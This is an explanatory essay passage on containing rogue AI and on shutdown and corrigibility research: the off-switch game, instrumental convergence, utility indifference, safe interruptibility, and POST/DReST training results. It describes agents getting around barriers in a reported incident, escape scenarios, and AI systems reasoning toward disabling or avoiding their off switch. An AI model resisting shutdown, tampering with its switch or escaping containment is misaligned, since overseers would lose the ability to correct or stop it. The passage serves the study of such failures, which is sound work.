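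Vermeer describes two AI tools for stopping a rogue AI, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

The vermin and the hunter would both spread through other people's computers and could themselves escape control. A kill switch in the vermin would give the rogue AI a way to disable them. A hunter under tight human control may be too constrained to defeat the rogue AI, though the hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find.

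Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work and less destructive than the other two options, but they are also the most speculative. An internet shutdown might contain the rogue AI without eliminating it. The pulse would do the most harm, and its result is very uncertain. He suggests combining the options, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only as a last resort, though even this might fail.

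Vermeer's pessimism applies to one country acting suddenly and alone. If governments and companies agree on plans beforehand, they could respond locally, regionally and nationally, with less damage. He therefore recommends preparing that coordination, researching other options and, above all, preventing the situation. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) also recommends that developers have rapid, flexible containment measures ready and that governments help protect model weights. Officials can also practise their response. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of an exercise in which participants, playing senior US security officials, had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

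### Containing, neutralising and recovering

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a plan for the range between a single data centre and Vermeer's last resorts. Gruetzemacher, who also peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Response plans can help only with the first, so the second calls for prevention. The costly cases fall into three classes, according to how much infrastructure people must restrict:

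- **Class 0:** people can contain the incident without disrupting more than one data centre.
- **Class 1:** authorities have to shut down groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2:** governments have to shut down critical infrastructure such as power over wide areas, which could endanger billions of people.

Authorities should move up a class only when the AI threatens roughly as much damage as the shutdown would cause. On this scale, OpenAI's July incident was Class 0.

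The response starts with containment, which cuts the AI off from the infrastructure it needs to act freely. The second step, neutralisation, removes the threat before anyone relaxes containment. OpenAI skipped neutralisation in early July, when it restarted its tests with agents whose behaviour had not changed.

A hostile AI could be much harder to neutralise because it might leave dormant copies that restart when restrictions end. The surest remedies are to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected hardware. If the model's weights were public, someone could start it again even after the hardware was replaced.

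Recovery then has to repair the damage from both the AI and the shutdown. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it. Gruetzemacher also proposes safeguards that software alone cannot override, such as a manual way to shut down power stations. These would be useful even against a superintelligence, but Gruetzemacher recognises that an AI might still persuade people to help it.

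The plan treats accidental loss of control as easier to handle than adversarial loss of control. When automated systems drive each other out of control, breaking the connection between them ends the process. An automatic circuit breaker can do this and reset quickly, as the futures exchange's five-second pause did in 2010. Such breakers are also politically easy to adopt, since markets and power grids already use them. An adversary, however, adapts to each measure, so authorities must escalate deliberately and keep every restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone.

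Responders would first have to know whether they were facing an accidental or an adversarial case, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification for later work. The July agents would have been hard to classify. Their cooperation looks accidental because nobody had told them to cooperate, but they got around barriers as an adversary would.

Gruetzemacher also counts gradual overdependence on AI as accidental, but the argument that accidents are easier to handle seems weak in that case. If people lose control of their institutions over ten years, no sudden event triggers a shutdown, and cutting off the AI becomes more disruptive each year.

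## When an AI would let itself be switched off

A kill switch may work on an AI that can get around outside controls only if the AI leaves the switch alone. Whether it does depends partly on whether its goals and beliefs give it a reason to. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives little reason to expect an AI to leave the switch alone if it is sure of its goal, and somewhat more reason if it is unsure.

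### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the pessimistic argument at an AI conference in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will resist unless its designers are very careful. Russell makes the same point more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised Omohundro's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a few means, including self-preservation, help with a wide range of final goals, so AIs with very different goals would probably pursue them. He called this thesis instrumental convergence.

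Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The AI takes whichever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It expects to achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off.
3. It can make shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the benefit.
4. It cares about nothing else that would outweigh the benefit.

If all four hold, the AI will try to prevent its own shutdown.

Omohundro defends the assumption that an AI would pursue its goals consistently by arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would keep travelling in circles. An AI able to improve itself would therefore remove such preferences. This argument gives less reason to expect consistency from current language models than from a self-improving AI.

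Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has objected that AIs will have no survival instinct unless people build one in. But according to Russell, any objective that people build in can have the same effect.

An agent may leave its off switch alone if disabling it takes too much time and effort. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone is worth 8 on average. If disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 1, the agent gets 9 by doing so. If it takes time and effort worth 3, the agent gets only 7, so it does better by leaving the switch alone.

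Gallow (2025), in *Instrumental Divergence*, criticises Bostrom for neglecting this step. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one, because they would have to give up too much and would probably fail. Gallow finds that an ideally rational AI with desires drawn at random from all possible desires would have at most a 50% chance of choosing its own survival. Gallow does find a bias towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave more choices open later, which can sometimes mean staying on.

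However, developers train agents to finish tasks rather than drawing their goals at random, and an agent usually has to be running to finish a task. Gallow's result therefore weakens the claim about every possible mind more than the claim about a coffee-fetching robot. But developers also train agents to follow instructions, which bears on the fourth premise. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro himself calls these drives tendencies that an AI will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

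### How far the argument reaches

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether the argument supports the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Researchers usually define the shutdown problem as designing a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not interfere with whether it is told. Thorstad narrows this to the "catastrophic shutdown problem", which covers only situations where the agent's actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad, so an agent that ignores a shutdown order while doing harmless arithmetic does not count as a failure.

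Narrowing the problem makes the argument harder to complete. An AI may have many goals, and some, such as respecting people's wishes, can conflict with staying on. A catastrophe would also make many goals much harder to achieve. The conclusion that an AI would resist shutdown even then depends on assuming that it cares little about people or that its other goals outweigh their loss. Thorstad complains that those who make the argument seldom state or defend such assumptions.

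Thorstad makes a similar complaint about two mathematical results. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects better results from staying on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. One assumption is that the agent does not mind the tampering itself. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can likewise change an agent's choice, either because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful or because the agent cares about doing as people ask.

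In the other result, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training determines an agent's values only in the situations it met during training, so every set of values that fits the training is equally likely. For each set that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favour staying on, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that learning does not work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new, and current models also apply much of what they learn to new situations.

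These objections show that the theorems prove less than people sometimes claim. But the objections are less reassuring to people who build kill switches, because most emergencies are far smaller than extinction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and what happened to Hugging Face did not make that score harder to get. Thorstad's point that a catastrophe would frustrate most goals does not help in such a case. The point about requests could help, but only if the agent treats a stop order as a reason to stop.

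Thorstad also worries that researchers who overestimate the problem will accept designs that make AI less useful than it needs to be.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a way to make a robot treat a stop order as a reason to stop. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. The proposal belongs to a broader approach, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) summarises in three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and it learns about them from how people behave.

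In the game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot does not. The robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it, which yields *U*, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

If the robot has to decide alone, its best option is to act when the average value E[*U*] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits and the person never errs, the person allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

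Waiting is never worse. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least E[*U*] and at least 0, so

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

For example, suppose the robot gives the action an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, the person blocks the action when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore gains 4, the average loss the person prevents, by leaving the off switch alone.

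This works only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth 2 and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the robot must treat a person pressing the switch as information about what that person wants. A robot that treats it as a random breakdown has good reason to guard against it.

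### How confidence wears deference away

People make mistakes, so suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting in the example is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds 1/3.

Here the robot would defer even to a poor supervisor who is wrong a third of the time, but the error rate it tolerates falls quickly as it becomes more confident. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot stops deferring when the person errs more than about 2% of the time.

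| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

With these payoffs, and with errors in both directions at HSE's typical rate of one in ten, the robot would stop deferring once it was about 95% sure it was right. At HSE's best case of one in a hundred, the limit would be about 99.5%. The calculation uses the robot's estimate of the error rate, which may differ from the real one, so training operators better helps only if the robot detects the improvement.

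Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. In that model, someone who allows an action worth +10 88% of the time would allow one worth −20 less than 2% of the time. Even then, a robot that is completely certain of *U* has reason to defer only to a person who never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

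Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not, it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Later work by Milli and others, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better than one that obeys every order. This supports disobedience only if the robot's model is good, and an operator reaching for a kill switch probably suspects that it isn't.

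Designers might make the robot very unsure of everything. This would strengthen its reason to wait but make it less useful, because it could no longer tell which actions were worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot helped the person most when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Uncertainty also tends to shrink with experience, so a robot that learns from watching people may defer at first but later stop, even though nobody has changed its goal.

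In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about *U* from those sources and then decide for itself.

### If the robot doubts the answer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) drops the assumption that the robot can be certain of learning what the person prefers. In its example, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. Rob does better to book without asking if the chance that her answer misleads it is more than about 1.2%.

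Rob might mishear Alice. She might also lie, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants, and a better microphone would not fix those problems. The example can be rebuilt with a figure less pessimistic than 1.2% by making Rob more confident. Designers could try to stop the robot from considering that an answer might be misleading, but an AI that could not consider this would be bad at many of the tasks people want done.

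Much of the off-switch game's appeal comes from a theorem about learning, which Neth traces to the statistician I. J. Good. According to the theorem, free information never makes a decision worse on average if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts that real AIs will meet these conditions. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and an agent that knows it may update wrongly can sometimes do better by refusing information. People may also want AIs that give extra weight to the worst case, and such agents sometimes avoid information because it might mislead them.

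Even an agent that always values information may not defer, because deferring also means giving up the choice, and a robot can listen to a person's answer and then ignore it. If the robot that is 99% sure its action is good hears "no" from a person who errs 5% of the time, it calculates that the action is still good with a probability of about 84%, and that going ahead is worth about 5. If the robot waited for a second person, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, and that person also said no, the probability would fall to about 22% and the robot would stop.

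Neth accepts that a robot with sensible starting beliefs should go ahead if it has good reason to think it is right. But researchers turned to robots that are uncertain about what people want because nobody knows how to write down the right goal, and writing down the right starting beliefs about people's preferences is presumably just as hard. With the wrong starting beliefs, a robot might permanently turn the sky orange as a side effect of fixing the climate, confident that people would approve.

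Neth argues that it is not enough for the robot to defer nearly always, because a single irreversible exception could be catastrophic. Neth also argues that exceptions would not be very rare, because people often mislead each other about their preferences. We can't tell from the hotel example how rare exceptions would be, since that depends on how confident real AIs are and what they believe about us. But a kill switch matters most when the operator and the AI disagree, and a confident AI will take the disagreement as a sign that the operator is mistaken.

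### If the robot knows more than the person

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the robot shares the person's interests. Even then, the robot sometimes acts without asking.

In their main example, a robot has code for deleting files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

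| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code would lose value on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, the person agrees. The average value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

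Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. Between these extremes, the robot may defer less when the person knows more. In a variant with three operating-system versions, the robot always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but it runs one type of code without asking when the person knows the full number. Letting the robot send more messages can also reduce how often it defers, if it still can't convey everything it has seen.

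If the robot could tell the person which code it had, that would solve the original problem. The person would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the robot could always wait. A supervisor is therefore much better off with a full account of what the robot knows than with a short summary, though a powerful AI may observe far more than a person could read.

In all these examples, acting without asking benefits the person on average, at least as the game measures value. Garber and colleagues warn that this measure may leave out things people care about, so a robot that avoids the switch to maximise it could do harm. They also do not know how often their more surprising cases occur outside constructed examples. Their model, like the original, ignores the value of the person's time. In the 99% example above, asking even a person who never errs improves the result by only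 0.2, so the robot would act without asking if waiting reduced the value by more than that.

### If the designers made a mistake

People install a kill switch partly in case they have built the system wrongly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the proof of deference assumes they have built it correctly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

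Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error in its program, so that it values the bad outcome at +54. The faulty robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as the theory requires, but it rates the risky action higher in both cases, so nothing the person says about their preferences can change its choice. The disaster happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

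Adding an off switch that the robot may obey or ignore does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. Nine robots in ten earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can press the switch, it takes that route and the loss returns.

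Changing the robot's rewards brings other problems. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly built robot shut down and do no work. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown, at least in the simple form Carey tried, works if avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if it would leave it slightly better off.

Testing the robot's understanding first is not enough either. In one proposal, the robot follows orders for a trial period, then acts on its own only if it has predicted the orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose program treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts every order correctly during the trial, then always performs the bad action.

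Carey concluded that stopping the robot should depend on as little of its program as possible. A small, simple module, which engineers could check rigorously, would detect the shutdown order and override everything else. Even if its goals and beliefs were wrong, the robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or damage it. Carey thought such a design quite feasible. Six years later, *Human Control* (2023), which Carey co-wrote, reported that nobody had yet found an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

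The module resembles a chemical plant's separate logic solver, but plant engineers do not have to worry that the main controller will try to bypass the valve.

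## Designing an AI that does not care whether it is switched off

An AI that lost nothing by being switched off would have no incentive to bypass its shutdown module. Designing one is difficult because the AI must still do useful work, and it should have no incentive to get itself switched off.

### What a corrigible AI has to do

An AI is corrigible, in the sense introduced by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. They set four minimum requirements:

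1. It lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct and stop it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

An AI could obey every stop order it received and still fail the last two.

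Soares and colleagues object to the obvious approach of penalising the AI for lying, blocking the button and so on. They argue that the AI would keep its original reason to deceive people and would look for a method that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and would rather remove the AI's reason to deceive.

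Researchers have studied a simplified version of the problem with a single button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal goal if nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal if somebody does. The combined goal has to make the agent shut down when the button is pressed, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should build other systems only if they also obey the button. If nobody presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

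### Paying the agent for what shutdown costs it

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. If it is certain that someone is about to press the shutdown button, it will give up as much as 8 units of utility to stop them.

Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong at Oxford, adds a correction to the agent's utility for shutting down.

| Correction | Value of running | Value of shutdown | What the agent would do |
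|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | Give up as much as 8 to prevent a certain press |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | Give up nothing either way |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | Give up as much as 2 to make sure of a press |

A correction that is too large may be as dangerous as no correction. If the agent cannot reach the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press it.

A fixed correction also goes out of date. If the agent's prospects improve until running is worth 30, shutdown with a correction of 8 is worth only 10, and the agent will give up as much as 20 to avoid it. The correction therefore has to be recalculated for each action the agent considers:

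correction = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody presses

Soares and colleagues prove that, in their three-step model, an agent with this correction shuts down when someone presses the button. Beforehand, it will not sacrifice anything, however small, to change the chance of a press. The simple version that Carey tested lacks this second guarantee because it sets the compensation only once the agent reaches the button.

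### Why an indifferent agent lets the button break

The same proof shows that, until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it believed nobody ever would. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that software which obeys stop orders takes slightly longer to write, so the project is worth 9.9 instead of 10. With that software, a shutdown is worth 2. Without it, a shutdown is worth −1,000, because the machines keep going with nobody in control. The correction adds 7.9 to the value of a shutdown in the first case and 1,010 in the second, so the agent expects 9.9 from the safe software and 10 from the unsafe software, whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore leaves out the stop function to gain 0.1.

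The correction rewards the agent for making its own shutdown disastrous, because the formula subtracts the shutdown utility and a worse shutdown therefore earns a larger reward. The reference page *utility indifference*, discussing a similar formula, warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. Armstrong's version avoids this failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

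A second fault is that the agent has a reason to make sure the button is pressed after bad news, as if this could prevent the bad news. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent then expects 10 if the button stays unpressed, and the correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the correction might fix this, but they consider the first fault harder to repair.

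*Human Control* contains a proof that, under certain conditions, utility indifference produces an agent that follows shutdown instructions and benefits its user. The user must remain vigilant, the agent must treat every instruction as possible, and caution must have no downside. The agent's earlier actions must also leave it able to obey, including through any systems it has built. This last assumption excludes the building-site case.

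This may be tolerable for a system like the hospital's scheduling agent, since a technician can test the switch every week. It is much less tolerable for an agent that writes software or starts other agents, because people would have to check everything it made.

Even the shutdown goal is hard to write down. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely would keep part of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button as a simplified case of correcting an AI, and did not expect to install their formula in a real system. They concluded that none of their designs met all the requirements.

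### Learning that ignores interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, addresses a different problem. An agent that learns by trial and error may change its behaviour because people keep interrupting it, even if it has no information about the switch.

In an example like theirs, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 6 or fetch a box from the yard for a reward of 10. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person stops the robot in the yard and sends it back inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

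Whether the robot learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of what comes next:

- **Q-learning:** reward + *γ* × the value of the best action available next
- **Sarsa:** reward + *γ* × the value of the action the agent actually takes next

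Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. For simplicity, let it be 1. Once the robot is in the yard, its best available action is to fetch the box, so Q-learning values going outside at 10 even if a person then forces the robot back in. Sarsa includes the forced returns, so it values going outside at 5. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by making Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen by itself.

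Their guarantee covers what the agent learns in the long run, and it holds only if the agent keeps trying every action often enough. It therefore doesn't apply if people interrupt the agent so often that it never learns what the yard is worth.

The result does not transfer directly to language models, because their reinforcement learning usually rewards each attempt as a whole. If an interrupted attempt gets a low score, training discourages everything that led up to the interruption, much as Sarsa does. This is another reason to keep the kill switch from affecting the score. But neither that precaution nor Orseau and Armstrong's change deals with an agent that already understands the switch and plans around it.

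*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes most shutdown proposals as either difficult to build with machine learning or difficult to test on present systems. It lists three exceptions with experimental support. The first is Orseau and Armstrong's work. The second is a 2025 method by Hudson, which changes the training environment so that the agent plans as if it could refuse shutdown requests without losing anything, but accepts them once people make them. Such an agent seems to have no more reason to keep its off switch working than one that is indifferent to shutdown. The third came from a set of theorems about why the problem is hard.

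### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues had shown that particular formulas fail. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked whether any agent with ordinary preferences could succeed, and proved three theorems.

Under the first theorem, which Thorstad criticises, an agent that expects better results from staying on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. It also implies that an agent that expects better results from a press will reliably try to cause one.

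The proof needs six assumptions. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available, and its preferences never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and is indifferent when one outcome in a gamble is replaced by another that it likes equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It does not object to tampering with the button as such.

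According to the second theorem, an agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other, so the first theorem matters in practice. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between stopping now with a report of quality 5 and finishing later with one of quality 8. If it cares at all about quality, improving the later report to 8.1 will make it prefer to keep running. A small change can therefore upset an exact balance, as the table of corrections also showed.

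Thornley's third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it values the future, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button. Suppose tampering today makes an agent 10 percentage points more likely to be running in ten days, when it would earn 100. An agent that values each day at 90% of the day before will sacrifice up to about 3.5 to tamper, while one that values each day at 99% will sacrifice up to about 9. Developers who want agents to handle long projects need those agents to be patient.

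Cullen and colleagues point out that theorems of this kind share an assumption called completeness. Given any two outcomes, a complete agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes training agents that are not complete.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests giving an agent Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent would have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

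For example, suppose an agent can write an analysis for an economist. The analysis can score 5 or 3 if the agent shuts down after 50,000 steps, and 9 or 7 if it shuts down after 100,000. A POST agent prefers 5 to 3 and 9 to 7, but has no preference between the short run that scores 5 and the long run that scores 9. It is not indifferent between these two runs, because raising the 9 to 10 does not make it prefer the long run.

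Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. So a POST agent picks a trajectory length at random and then does the best work it can within that length.

Outside such simple choices, an agent usually faces probabilities. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property called neutrality, which roughly means that the agent never pays to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Suppose an agent is drafting a speech:

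| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 65% | 3 | 10 | 5.45 |
| Ask for extra computing priority | 30% | 1 | 8 | 5.90 |

An agent that maximises its average score asks for the extra priority because this makes a late shutdown more likely. A neutral agent carries on without asking, because asking would make the speech worse no matter when the shutdown came. It acts as if it could not affect when it is shut down.

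### Training for neutrality

To train POST agents, Thornley and colleagues use a scoring rule called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same task many times and cannot remember which lengths it chose before. On attempt *i*, its reward is

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (score ÷ best possible score at that length)

where *λ* is between 0 and 1, *a* is how many times it has already chosen that length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The division makes the best short run and the best long run equally good to begin with. The first factor then penalises repetition.

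Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, the best long run earns 0.9 and the best short run earns about 1.11. The agent would gain by alternating, but it cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best option is to choose at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents this way in a single gridworld, a small game played on squares. They also proved that any policy earning the highest expected reward under this rule chooses evenly between lengths and performs as well as possible at each.

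Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks that move around gridworlds collecting coins. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. They trained the agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Agents trained with an ordinary reward always chose the same run length in a given grid. DReST agents scored about 0.75 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing between two lengths evenly. They also collected 11% to 17% more of the coins available at their chosen length than the ordinary agents did, possibly because acting randomly stopped them from memorising the training grids.

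The team also fine-tuned language models. In April 2026 it reported near-perfect results for one model, but later found that some of these results were partly due to the order in which it had listed the options. It reran the experiments using a randomised order and four larger models. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* gives the new figures, updated in October 2026.

On unfamiliar tasks like the economist's analysis, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for choosing evenly between lengths, compared with at most 0.06 for models given ordinary fine-tuning. With so few answers per question, a fair coin would have averaged only about 0.90. The DReST models still chose the better piece of work at each length almost every time.

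The harder test used 500 choices like the one about the speech, which involved probabilities that the training had not included. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the model paid to make a late shutdown more likely. In the last two columns, paying raised the average score only slightly.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DReST | Ordinary, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
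| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the right direction. General randomness probably doesn't explain this, because it would push the figures towards 50%, and two of them fell below that. But the models still paid in 66% to 93% of answers on the main test, and a neutral agent would never pay. They were also choosing between descriptions of shutdowns, rather than facing shutdown in the middle of a real job.

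### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents much less useful. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button for more time and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 3. If the second coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral one averages 51, and this gap grows without limit as the second coin's value rises.

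Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that they will be richer in both cases if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, because they would pursue their goals in the wider world while treating the chance of shutdown as fixed. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this. Some loss of usefulness is intended, because the operator should decide how long an agent runs, but neutrality could also make agents less useful in unwelcome ways. For example, if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a neutral robot would not detour to recharge if that left it with less work done at every possible stopping time, so someone would have to plug it in.

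For a kill switch, the more worrying gap is that neutrality only stops an agent from giving something up to avoid shutdown. If moving a job to a faster server would improve the work no matter when the agent was shut down, a neutral agent would move it, even if the operator could not reach the new server. The researchers included such choices to check that the trained models still behaved sensibly. The models influenced their own shutdown in 95% to 100% of those answers, as they should have.

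Starting other agents raises the same difficulty. In a reply to a reader, the team concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee here. It argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing from people who might stop it. This argument is reasonable for copies but weaker when an agent can call on another company's model, which nobody has trained to be neutral.

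POST is meant as a failsafe, so that an agent with the wrong goals still does not resist shutdown. It adds little protection if training it reliably is as hard as training the right goals. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare POST with alternatives.

### Putting shutdown above everything else

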